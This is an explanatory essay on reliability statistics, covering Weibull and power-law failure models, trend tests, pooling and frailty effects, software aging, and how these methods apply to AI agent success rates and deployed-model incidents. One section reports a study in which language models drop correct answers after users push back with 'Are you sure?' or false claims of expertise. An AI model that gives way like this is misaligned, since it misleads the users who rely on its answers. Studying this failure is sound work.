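For such a system, engineers model the intensity, the rate at which it fails at a given age, counting every failure and not just the first. The most popular model is the power-law process, with the intensity

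λβt^(β−1)

where t is the system's total age. The expected number of failures up to age t is λt^β. If β is 1, the intensity is simply λ.

Apart from notation, this is the Weibull hazard. The time to the system's first failure follows a Weibull distribution with the same β, which is why some engineers call the model a "Weibull process". NIST advises against the name because it leads people to confuse two kinds of data. In the power-law process, β describes how one system changes across its repairs. If β is below 1, failures become rarer as the system ages, usually because someone is finding and removing faults; if it is above 1, they become more frequent. A β of 0.6 from such a record means that a single system is improving, so an engineer would be wrong to read it as infant mortality in a batch with some defective units.

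For n repeated failures modeled as a power-law process, the standard error of β is about β/√n, the same as for n failures in a fleet where most units survive.

### What a repair does to the clock

A repair can reset a system's age to zero or leave it unchanged (Lindqvist, 2006, *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*). A perfect repair makes the system like new, so the risk of failure depends only on the time since the last failure. A minimal repair returns the system to its condition just before it failed, so the risk continues as if the failure had never happened. Engineers call these "as good as new" and "as bad as old" (*Objective Bayesian Inference for Repairable System Subject to Competing Risks*, 2018).

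Suppose a machine's time to first failure follows a Weibull distribution with a β of 2 and an η of 12 months, and the machine fails at 10 months. Two months after a good-as-new repair, its failure rate is 0.028 per month. Two months after a bad-as-old repair, it is 0.167 per month, six times as high. If β were 1, the failure rate would be the same after either repair, because it would not depend on the machine's age.

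If each repair leaves the system as good as new, the gaps between failures are a sample of independent lifetimes, so it is legitimate to fit a Weibull distribution to them. If repairs leave the system as bad as old, the failures follow a process like the power law, and the engineer has to track the system's total age. Real repairs often fall somewhere in between. Lindqvist mentions a tractor whose engine is replaced after each failure but whose other parts are not maintained. Models of such cases give the system a "virtual age" that each repair reduces by some amount, but he notes that maintenance staff rarely record exactly what kind of repair took place.

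Restarting an AI model with the same weights after a crash is close to a bad-as-old repair, because the model keeps all its flaws. A software patch doesn't fit either extreme very well, since removing a flaw can leave the model better than it was on its first day. Reliability growth models describe this situation.

### How a Weibull fit hides a trend

NIST describes a prototype that ran for 1,500 hours while a team traced every failure to its cause and fixed the design. It failed ten times, at 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1,299 and 1,478 hours. Seven of the ten failures came in the first half of the test.

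The gaps between failures were 5, 35, 3, 132, 214, 323, 35, 48, 504 and 179 hours. Fitting a Weibull distribution to these gaps gives a β of 0.79. A second machine with the same gaps in reverse order would fail three times in the first 750 hours and seven times in the next 750, so it would seem to be deteriorating. A Weibull fit to its gaps would also give 0.79, because the likelihood is a product of one factor per gap, and the order of the factors doesn't change the product.

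The power-law process uses the ages at failure, so it does depend on the order. If T is the length of the record, the maximum likelihood estimate is

β = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

| | Prototype | Same gaps reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in first and second half | 7 and 3 | 3 and 7 |
| Weibull β fitted to the gaps | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Power-law β | 0.54 | 2.05 |

Lindqvist recounts that Harold Ascher and Harry Feingold, in their 1984 book on repairable systems, used simple examples to show how wrong the conclusions can be when analysts ignore a trend in the times between failures and treat them as independent draws from one distribution. In 1996, *Trend testing in reliability engineering* (Bohoris) still described fitting lifetime distributions to maintenance data as a very common but possibly invalid tendency.

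The trend also matters for the inspection interval. The prototype failed once every 150 hours on average, but the power-law fit gives a rate of about one failure every 280 hours at the end of the test. NIST's model assumes that the rate stays at its final level once the fixes stop. An engineer who used the average for λ would therefore inspect the finished machine more often than necessary. With the reversed record, using the average would lead to too few inspections.

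### Testing for a trend before fitting anything

According to Lindqvist, the standard procedure is to test first for a trend in the gaps between failures. If there is none, the engineer can treat the gaps as lifetimes and fit a Weibull distribution to them. Otherwise, the engineer needs a model in which the failure intensity changes with the system's age.

The Laplace test is one of the oldest ways to check. If a system fails at a constant rate, its failures should be scattered evenly over the period from 0 to T, so their average age should be close to T/2. An improving system has too many early failures and a lower average, while a deteriorating system has a higher one. The test measures the discrepancy in standard errors:

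z = (Σtᵢ − nT/2) / (T√(n/12))

With no trend, z is approximately a standard normal variable. A value below −1.645 is evidence of improvement at the 5% level, and a value above 1.645 is evidence of deterioration. (Some versions, including NIST's, reverse the sign.)

The prototype's ten failure ages add up to 5,683 hours. With no trend, the expected total is 10 × 750, or 7,500. The denominator of z is 1,500 × √(10/12), or 1,369, so z is −1,817/1,369, or −1.33, which suggests improvement but isn't significant. For the reversed record, the ages add up to 10,575 hours and z is 2.25, which is significant.

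Other tests give a clearer answer for the prototype. NIST counts how often a later gap is longer than an earlier one, and the result, 33 of 45 possible pairs, is just enough for significance at the 5% level. NIST also applies the Military Handbook test, which uses the logarithms of the ages and therefore gives more weight to the three failures in the first 43 hours. Under that test, the probability of such an apparent improvement arising by chance is about 1.1%. NIST recommends it when the alternative to a constant rate is a power law, whereas the Laplace test is best at detecting an intensity that changes exponentially. The engineer should choose a test before seeing the results, since picking the most favourable of the three makes false alarms more likely.

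A significant Laplace result can also mislead. The test checks for a constant rate with exponential gaps, so irregular gaps can produce a large z without any trend. Lindqvist describes Lewis and Robinson's remedy, which divides z by the coefficient of variation of the gaps (their standard deviation divided by their mean). Here the coefficient is about 1.1, so the two z values shrink to −1.20 and 2.03, and the conclusions don't change.

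The opposite error, missing a real trend, is probably more common with short records. The prototype's estimated β of 0.54 indicated strong improvement, but the Laplace test did not detect it with ten failures. An operator who finds no significant trend in six incidents has learned very little about whether there is one.

### Which kind of data is a list of AI incidents?

A list of incidents involving one deployed AI model records repeated failures, since the company patches the model and keeps the service running. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* likewise says that recurrent events in AI systems come mainly from software, while failure times come mainly from hardware. Its main example of recurrent events is drivers having to take over from self-driving cars.

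The suitable tools for such a list are therefore a trend test and, if there is a trend, a model such as the power law. A β below 1 would mean incidents are becoming rarer, perhaps because the fixes work, and a β above 1 would mean they are becoming more frequent. Neither would show how the hazard of an unmodified model changes with age. If use of the model is growing, the operator should also run the test with time measured in queries instead of days.

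A public list of failures across many companies' models is even less like a sample of lifetimes. It combines many series of repeated failures, usually without each system's start date. Mixing dissimilar systems can also distort the shape estimate, even when no individual system changes.

An operator who wants to estimate a Weibull β in the original sense has to follow many separate models from deployment until each first falls below the test threshold, and record those that never do. If 8 of 40 models have failed, the 95% interval for β runs from about half to twice the estimate. The failures also have to be independent. If one flaw in a shared base model pulls five of the eight below the threshold in the same week, the operator has closer to four independent failures than eight.

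## Why can pooled data show a falling hazard when no system improves?

Suppose an operator deploys 100 models. Fifty are fragile, with a constant hazard of 0.2 per month, and fifty are sturdy, with a constant hazard of 0.02. No model gets better or worse with age, and the operator can't tell the two kinds apart. On average, the records will look like this:

| Months since deployment | Fragile models still working | Sturdy models still working | Pooled hazard per month |
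|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.110 |
| 3 | 27 | 47 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 15 | 44 | 0.066 |
| 12 | 5 | 39 | 0.039 |
| 24 | fewer than 1 | 31 | 0.022 |

The pooled hazard falls by almost two-thirds in a year because the fragile models fail first and leave mostly sturdy ones behind. A Weibull curve that passes through the pooled survival at 3 and 12 months has a β of 0.74, which engineers would normally interpret as infant mortality. The same thing happens in the textbook example of a batch with some defective units.

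### How mixing lowers the hazard

*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 1963, reprinted in 2000) describes the classic example, air conditioning failures in a fleet of jet airplanes. The pooled failure times seemed to show a decreasing hazard. When Proschan analysed each airplane separately, the hazard was constant, but it differed from one airplane to the next. He explained the pooled result with a theorem that a mixture of distributions doesn't have a rising hazard if none of the distributions in it has one.

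The converse doesn't hold, because units that wear out can also produce a falling pooled hazard. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994), in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, derive the condition for two groups. Let h₁ and h₂ be the groups' hazards at some age, and let w₁ and w₂ be their shares of the units still working. The slope of the pooled hazard is then

w₁h₁′ + w₂h₂′ − w₁w₂(h₁ − h₂)²

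The first two terms are the average slope of the individual hazards. The last term is the effect of the riskier units dropping out, which always lowers the slope. For the 100 models at deployment, the first two terms are zero and the last is ¼ × 0.18², so the pooled hazard initially falls at about 0.008 a month.

In one of Gurland and Sethuraman's examples, 70% of the units wear out with a β of 1.5 and the other 30% have a very low constant hazard. The pooled hazard rises at first, but it starts to fall when about half of the wearing units are still working, even though each of those units keeps getting more likely to fail. A workshop that saw only the pooled curve might conclude that planned replacement is pointless after that age, although it could still be worthwhile for the wearing units. Even when 95% of the units wear out with a β of 3, the pooled hazard starts to fall once only a tenth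 of those units are left.

Because most populations don't divide into two groups, demographers give each individual a frailty, an unobserved number that multiplies their hazard. Someone with a frailty of 2 has twice the standard risk at every age. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) developed life tables for such populations and concluded that methods that ignore frailty underestimate how fast individuals age. In *The Deviant Dynamics*, Vaupel and Yashin likewise explain that individual death rates rise faster than the rate observed for a whole cohort. Their *Heterogeneity's ruses* (1985) extends the argument to machines and warns that population patterns can lead to bad policy if an intervention depends on how individuals respond.

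Differences in frailty can make the pooled hazard fall substantially even when each unit's hazard is constant. If each unit's hazard is λ times its frailty, and the frailties follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the pooled survival function is 1/(1 + λt). The pooled hazard is then λ/(1 + λt), which starts at λ and falls to λ/2 at t = 1/λ.

### AI agents, with human working time as the clock

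Analysts have fitted Weibull shapes to AI agents mainly in one setting, where the clock is task length rather than time since deployment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives agents tasks and measures each task's length by how long a human needs to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Survival analysis can be applied by treating length as age, so an agent that completes a 30-minute task has "survived" 30 minutes of human working time. METR's data show whether the agent completed the task but not where it went wrong, so each run resembles a single inspection at one age.

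Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard per minute of the time a human would need for the task. He reasoned that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole. If so, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task would have a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, should also be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

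A constant hazard did not fit the human data as well. Humans succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would give them about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that humans might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the graph might combine people of different ability. In a footnote he added that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could have the same effect on the curves for agents.

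In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The fitted β was below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Because of this result, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He noted that β had changed little as models improved, and that nearly all the progress came from a lower hazard at every point in a task.

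The difference matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 1 would succeed on 6% of four-hour tasks and be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds. With the same 50% horizon and a β of 0.6, it would succeed on 20% of four-hour tasks but be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 3 seconds.

Ord also reported that METR's curve, the log-logistic, fitted slightly better than the Weibull. The two are hard to tell apart near the 50% horizon, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. He slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance, but concluded that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

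### Why the pooled fit cannot settle the question

A falling hazard within a task would mean that an agent still working after the first hour is less likely to fail in the next few minutes than it was at the start. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Hamilton's fits don't establish this. Pooling tasks that each have a different constant hazard can produce the same falling curve, as it did with Proschan's airplanes.

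Zhao gives each task a frailty Z, which represents its difficulty per minute. Write k for the shape parameter within a single task, to keep it apart from the β fitted to the pooled data. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

exp[−Z(t/s)^k]

where s sets the time scale. The pooled success rate is the average of this expression over all the tasks of length t. For one family of frailty distributions, known as positive stable distributions, the average is simple. Each has an index α between 0 and 1, and averaging exp(−Zu) over the tasks gives exp(−u^α). With (t/s)^k in place of u, the pooled success rate becomes

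exp[−(t/s)^(αk)]

This is a Weibull curve with β = αk. A pooled β of 0.6 could therefore come from identical tasks with k = 0.6, from varied tasks with a constant hazard (k = 1, α = 0.6), or from even more varied tasks with a steeply rising hazard (k = 2, α = 0.3). All three give exactly the same curve, so no amount of data on single runs could distinguish them.

Since α can't exceed 1, mixing can lower β but not raise it. Zhao proves this for any distribution of frailty that doesn't depend on task length, so a pooled β of 0.6 means only that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and widely varying difficulty, a Weibull fit to single runs gave a β of 0.532.

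METR's log-logistic curve has the same limitation. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with either a constant or a rising hazard within every task. If the ratio is above a quarter, only a rising hazard fits within Zhao's model. Ord's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which is a ratio of almost exactly a quarter.

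### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same task show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks. If the tasks are equally hard, two independent runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed half the time.

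In Zhao's model, the chance that both runs succeed on a given task is exp[−2Z(t/s)^k]. The factor of 2 has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times as long, so the chance of two successes at length t equals the chance of one success at length 2^(1/k) × t. This lets us calculate k from the data.

For example, suppose both runs succeed on 40% of one-hour tasks. The analyst then finds the task length at which single runs succeed 40% of the time. If that length is two hours, k is 1 and the hazard is constant. If it is about 85 minutes, k is 2 and the hazard rises within a task. If it is about 190 minutes, k is 0.6 and the hazard falls.

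This method requires the runs to be independent once the task is fixed. Runs launched together may share a server fault, or the model may produce nearly the same output each time. The runs would then agree more often than independent runs would, and the analyst would overestimate k. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches, which removes correlation caused by conditions within a batch but not correlation caused by conditions that affect all the batches.

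### Is the start of a long task as hard as a short task?

Even if the analyst estimates k correctly, interpreting it as a change in the hazard within a task depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, which is that the first 30 minutes of a two-hour task are as hard as a complete 30-minute task. This could easily be false. For instance, a two-hour programming task may come with a larger codebase, which makes even the first edit harder.

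If longer tasks are harder from the start, success rates drop faster with length than the extra steps alone would cause. An analyst who makes the prefix assumption will attribute the whole drop to a hazard that rises during the task. This error makes the estimate of k too high, whereas mixing tasks of different difficulty makes the estimate of β too low.

Analysts can't detect the error from METR's data, because each task has only one length. As long as the chance of success falls with length, they can fit a single survival curve to the results and treat every short task as the beginning of a longer one. Zhao proves that data on final outcomes can rule out this prefix assumption only in special cases, such as when agents do better on longer tasks. A proper test has to record whether a run is still correct at a checkpoint shared by two tasks of different lengths.

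Zhao ran such a test in four preregistered experiments on chains of arithmetic. The model receives a starting value and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the previous value by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. Each 24-step chain is the first half of a 48-step chain, so any difference in success on those 24 steps must come from the rest of the longer prompt or from what the model has to do with it. Each experiment used 100 new chains, with eight runs per chain at each length.

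| Experiment | Model | Steps compared | Drop in success on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, two sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Breakdown of causes | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 of 800 did when it continued to step 48. The prefix assumption failed in all four experiments.

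Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists, which added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Lengthening the lists while still asking for 24 values lowered success by 11.5 points, and asking for 48 values lowered it by only another 1.3. An extra sentence in some prompts accounts for the remaining difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half the drop, and asking for more values also had a clear effect. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and presented the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to the level for short tasks.

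If the second half of a chain is no riskier than the first, the chance of finishing the whole chain is at least the square of the chance of finishing half. In every experiment, the success rate on whole chains was well below that square, so the hazard must have been higher in the second half for at least some chains. This comparison uses two checkpoints in the same runs and doesn't need the prefix assumption.

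Using only the final outcomes would have exaggerated the rise in hazard. In one of the experiments, an estimator that corrects for frailty gave a k of 7.45 from final outcomes at different lengths, but 4.20 from checkpoints within the long runs, so the error can be large. The experiments tested two fairly small models on arithmetic puzzles, so we can infer little from either number about an agent that writes software.

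### What METR's data give after the correction

Zhao then applied the repeated-run method to METR's two public releases, which contain about 42,000 and 24,000 runs. Across more than 600 combinations of models and analysis choices, no 95% interval for k lay entirely below 1. The evidence for a falling hazard within tasks therefore disappears once the analysis allows for differences between tasks, although this doesn't prove that the hazard never falls.

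The evidence for a rising hazard is less consistent. In the older release, five models had a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, and for all five the interval for k lay entirely above 1 when Zhao compared runs from different batches. In the newer release, the same was true of three of the five such models with enough data. For GPT-5, k was 3.3 (interval about 1.9 to 8.1) in the older release and 2.2 (1.2 to 4.4) in the newer one. But when Zhao kept only the tasks on which humans had been timed, the interval lay entirely above 1 for only three of the five long-horizon models in the older release and none of the ten in the newer one.

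Zhao reports that an anonymous 2026 paper under review, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, independently reached a similar conclusion. The paper also uses repeated runs to estimate how task difficulty varies, and it finds corrected shapes above 1. It shows that if difficulty grows as a power of task length, the fitted shape is the sum of that exponent and k. A corrected shape of 1.5 could therefore mean a constant hazard within each task (k = 1) and difficulty that grows as the square root of length.

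Ord's 2026 conclusion that hazards decline within tasks no longer has much support. It is still unclear whether they are constant or rising, because both corrected analyses depend on the assumption that failed in Zhao's experiments. METR could help resolve this by recording checkpoints and running some tasks at two lengths.

### Failures within a conversation

Time to failure can also be measured in conversation turns. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, asked nine models questions and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. In each one, they then challenged the model up to eight times with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a false claim of expertise, and counted the first wrong answer as the failure. They censored conversations that stayed correct through all eight challenges. The data cover 36,951 turns.

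Weibull models were among the best at predicting when a conversation would fail. An abrupt change between one user message and the next sharply raised the hazard. Change accumulated over the conversation seemed to lower it, and Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt as the conversation goes on.

Selection is at least as plausible an explanation as a protective effect of accumulated change. Conversations about questions that a model answers reliably last longer, so change has more turns over which to accumulate. The statistical models adjusted for subject and broad difficulty level but not for the difficulty of each question. The paper also reports that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change failed early, at a median of 4.2 turns, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

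The predictions can be useful even if the explanation is wrong. A Weibull-based monitor raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the 88 failing test conversations, typically two turns ahead. It also raised an alert in 19% of the 52 conversations that stayed correct. An operator could use such alerts as warnings, as in condition-based maintenance, but they concern the next few turns of a conversation, not the age of the deployed model.

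### Reading a pooled β for deployed models

An operator who records only the first failure of each deployed model is in the same position as an analyst with one run per task. A fitted β below 1 could mean that some models are getting safer, or that the fragile ones are failing first. Collecting more first failures would narrow the interval around β without separating these explanations. Public lists can mix even more varied systems. A list of medical-device recalls, for example, combines products from many makers.

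The falling pooled hazard can still be useful for prediction. In the 100-model example, a model that has worked for a year has a 10% chance of being fragile, compared with 50% at the start. If the operator knows nothing else about the model, 0.039 per month is the right estimate of its current hazard. Because the best inspection interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the hazard, the operator could reasonably inspect at intervals about 70% longer than at deployment.

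But the model itself hasn't changed, and the operator has only learned more about which kind it probably is. If other evidence shows that it is a fragile model, its hazard after a year is still 0.2 per month, as it was on the first day. So the operator has no reason to keep an old model in service on the grounds that age has made it safer, or to assume that a new model will go through a dangerous early period.

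Proschan analysed each airplane separately, and an operator can partly check for mixing in a similar way, by grouping the models by base model, type of task or customer and fitting a Weibull distribution to each group. If β moves towards 1 within the groups, mixing explains at least part of the fall in the pooled hazard. Some differences will remain within each group, so a β that stays below 1 doesn't prove that individual models improve. Several deployments of the same model might serve as repeated runs, but only if they fail independently.

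Mixing constant hazards can produce a β above 1 only if the operator has followed some models for longer than others. Suppose the 50 fragile models went live a year ago and the 50 sturdy ones, from a newer generation, went live three months ago. The pooled hazard is about 0.1 per month over the first three months of age, then jumps to 0.2 because only the fragile models have records beyond that age. A Weibull fit would suggest wear-out, although no model has deteriorated. This could easily happen with AI models if newer ones are more reliable, so the operator should fit each generation separately before concluding anything from a β above 1.

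## Does ordinary software wear out?

A bearing loses metal as it turns, but a program that has run for 10,000 hours has the same instructions it had at release. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the standard argument that software therefore doesn't wear out. Hardware can fail because a part breaks, wears down or is damaged by its surroundings, while software fails because of design mistakes that are there from the start. If an input reaches a fault when the program is in a given internal state, the same input in the same state will produce the same wrong answer a year later.

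Failures still look random because nobody can predict when users will supply such an input. Linger, in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software*, contrasts this with factory quality control, where the statistics describe physical differences between items. Copies of a program are identical "bit for bit", so the statistics have to describe how people use it.

### Constant hazard from fixed faults

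Suppose a program handles K inputs an hour and each has a probability p of reaching a fault. The chance that the program gets through t hours without failing is (1 − p)^(Kt). When p is small, this is almost exactly

S(t) = exp(−Kpt)

which is a Weibull survival function with a β of 1 and a constant hazard of Kp. Take a control program that handles 10 inputs a second, or 36,000 an hour, with a p of one in 100 million. Its hazard is 0.00036 per hour, so it has a 30% chance of failing in its first 1,000 hours. If it survives those, it has a 30% chance of failing in the next 1,000.

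An experiment by Nagel and Skrivan supports this result. They ran programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs, and their report, *Software reliability*, describes the times between failures as very nearly exponential. Real inputs are less independent. Successive readings from an aircraft's sensors differ only slightly, so a program that fails on one reading may well fail on the next few, producing a burst of failures.

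The value of p depends on the inputs as well as the faults, so the hazard stays constant only if both the code and the way it is used stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Chillarege and Bassin followed a large operating system for two years after its release in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (1995), and found that the mix of events turning faults into failures changed as the product got older.

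### How fixing faults lowers the failure rate

If programmers remove each fault after it causes a failure, p falls and the program shows reliability growth. One of the simplest models of this process, by Goel and Okumoto, starts with a total of *a* faults. Each causes failures at the same rate, b per hour of running time, until it has caused one and the programmers fix it. The chance that a particular fault is still in the program after t hours is exp(−bt), so the expected number found by then is

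m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

The remaining faults cause failures at a combined rate of abe^(−bt) per hour.

Suppose testers find 60 faults in the first 100 hours and 24 in the next 100. In this model, the expected number found falls by the same factor every 100 hours, here 24/60, or 0.4, so b is −ln(0.4)/100, or about 0.0092 per hour. The next three 100-hour periods should yield about 10 faults, then 4, then 1 or 2. The expected total is 60/(1 − 0.4), or 100 faults, so 16 remain after 200 hours and the program fails about once every 7 hours. After another 200 hours of testing and fixing, between two and three faults should remain, and the program should fail about once every 43 hours.

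Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, compared nine models on software from Tandem Computers, and this simple model gave the most stable and accurate predictions. For one release, it predicted that customers would find 33 more faults, and they found 34 in the first year. For two releases combined, the figures were 33 and 28, and for another release they were 10 and 9. But Wood had to adapt the data or the method to each release, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. He also found that the models gave credible results only when he measured time by how long the processors had been running the tests, not by calendar time or the number of tests.

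The model's weakest assumption is that all faults have the same failure rate, which implies that each fix lowers the program's failure probability by the same amount. Butler and Finelli reproduce figures for one of Nagel and Skrivan's programs in which one fix cut the probability of failure per input from 0.98 to 0.11. A later fix cut it from 0.0026 to 0.0021, a reduction less than a thousandth as large.

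Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the earliest fixes help most. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. The testers needed almost twelve times as much running time to make the program 3.6 times as reliable. A model that assumes every fault causes failures at the same rate tends to miss this slowdown and underestimate how many faults remain.

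The model also assumes that every fix works and adds no new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that most growth models either make this assumption or average out the setbacks. They consider this a serious omission for critical systems, because there is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do.

### What a Weibull shape adds to a growth model

Replacing the exponential term with a Weibull one gives

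m(t) = a(1 − exp[−(t/η)^β])

Here β describes how long it takes to discover a fault. With a β below 1, discoveries come quickly at first and then trail off slowly, as one would expect if the faults have very different failure rates. The same selection effect lowers the pooled hazard of a mixed fleet, where machines drop out instead of faults. With a β above 1, discoveries speed up before they slow down, perhaps because testers are still learning the product or are running more tests each week. So a growth model can have a β above 1 even though the program is improving throughout.

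The extra parameter can change the forecast considerably. A β of 0.7 fits the counts of 60 and 24 exactly as well as a β of 1, but it implies a total of 144 faults, with 60 remaining instead of 16. It predicts about 15 discoveries in the third period of 100 hours, compared with about 10 for a β of 1. Counts of that size vary by three or four through chance alone, so even a third period might not show which value is better.

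Like the power-law process, this model can describe a falling failure rate. But it assumes a finite number of faults, so its failure rate eventually falls toward zero faster than any power law.

### Adams and the faults that almost never matter

In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM estimated how often individual faults caused failures in nine of the company's major products. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce his results, grouping the faults by how long a single user would have to run the software, on average, to see each one cause a failure:

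| Average running time per failure (years) | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest groups contain 61.6% of the faults but cause only 2.9% of the failures that a typical user sees, while 53.7% of those failures come from the two most frequent groups, which contain 1.4% of the faults. The pattern was very similar across all nine products. A fault that a given user would encounter once every 5,000 years appears about every five years among 1,000 users, which is how such rare faults are discovered.

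Adams wanted to know whether customers should install fixes before the faults caused them trouble. Over five years, a user has a 96% chance of encountering a fault from the last row of the table, but only a 0.1% chance for one from the first row. If installing a fix has a 1% chance of causing a new failure, the user is better off without the fix for the rare fault. Cobb and Mills report that most of the failures Adams traced came from mistakes made while fixing something else, so this risk was considerable.

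He concluded that most of the benefit of preventive fixes comes from removing a small number of troublesome faults, which customers find early in a product's life. Once the code has had hundreds of months of use, a typical user should usually install a fix only after the fault causes a problem. Nowlan and Heap argue against routine overhauls of complex equipment on similar grounds.

Adams's argument applies to failures that arise by chance in ordinary use. An attacker who knows about a security flaw can trigger it at will, so a fault that would otherwise appear once in 5,000 years may still need an urgent fix.

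### Running programs can age

A running program also has an internal state, which includes its memory, counters and open files. A fault may damage this state slightly without causing an immediate failure. For example, a server that sometimes fails to release the memory it reserves for a request has less and less free memory, until it slows down or crashes. Engineers call this build-up of damage software aging. The program's instructions haven't changed, but the hazard rises with the time since it last started.

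The usual remedy is a scheduled restart. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, describe stopping a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it from a clean internal state. They recommend doing this when the server is least busy. Garg, Telek and colleagues (1995), in *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net*, also treat the restart as a renewal that prevents or at least postpones a crash.

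A famous example comes from the 1991 Gulf War. On 25 February, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office traced the failure to the way the Patriot's computer handled time, in GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The system counted tenths of a second since it had started. To predict where a Scud would appear next, it had to convert this count into a number with a fractional part, and its 24-bit registers could not hold the result precisely. The error grew in proportion to the running time:

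| Hours since restart | Error in time (seconds) | Shift in where the radar looked (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After running for about 20 hours, the radar would look so far from the right place that it could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so it had probably been unable to track one for more than three days. The crew had no sign of this hidden failure until a Scud arrived.

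Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. If the crew had done this every 8 hours, the error would have stayed tolerable, and the battery would have been out of action about 0.3% of the time. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing the shift. Officials assumed other crews did not run the system for so long, and they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

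The Boeing 787 had a fault with equally predictable timing. According to a directive from the US Federal Aviation Administration (Federal Register, 2015), a counter in each of the airplane's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into a failsafe mode. The counter was probably a signed 32-bit integer that advanced a hundred times a second, which would overflow after 248.6 days. If the four main units had started at the same time, they would all switch off together, and the airplane would lose all its alternating current, even in flight.

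Boeing found the fault in laboratory tests. The FAA then required airlines to switch off each airplane's power at least once every 120 days, which it estimated would take one hour and cost $85. An airplane that missed one shutdown would still have been on for only 240 days by the next. In 2018 the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* required airlines to install new software in the control units, after which they could stop the repeated shutdowns. The installation cost about $425 per airplane, the same as five shutdowns, not counting some related updates.

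Both examples meet the conditions for age replacement if age means time since the last restart. The hazard rises sharply with that age, and a restart brings it back down. If crews had recorded how many hours each Patriot ran before it could no longer track Scuds, the values would have clustered near 20 and the fitted β would have been very high. Calendar age would not have helped them predict failure, because an old Patriot that had just restarted had the same clock error as a new one.

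For less predictable failures, such as crashes from memory leaks, the operator must balance the costs of restarts and crashes. Dohi's *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* extends Huang and colleagues' model and derives the restart schedule with the lowest expected cost per unit of time. In the simplest case, the calculation is the same as for deciding when to replace a part.

### Do servers that run language models age?

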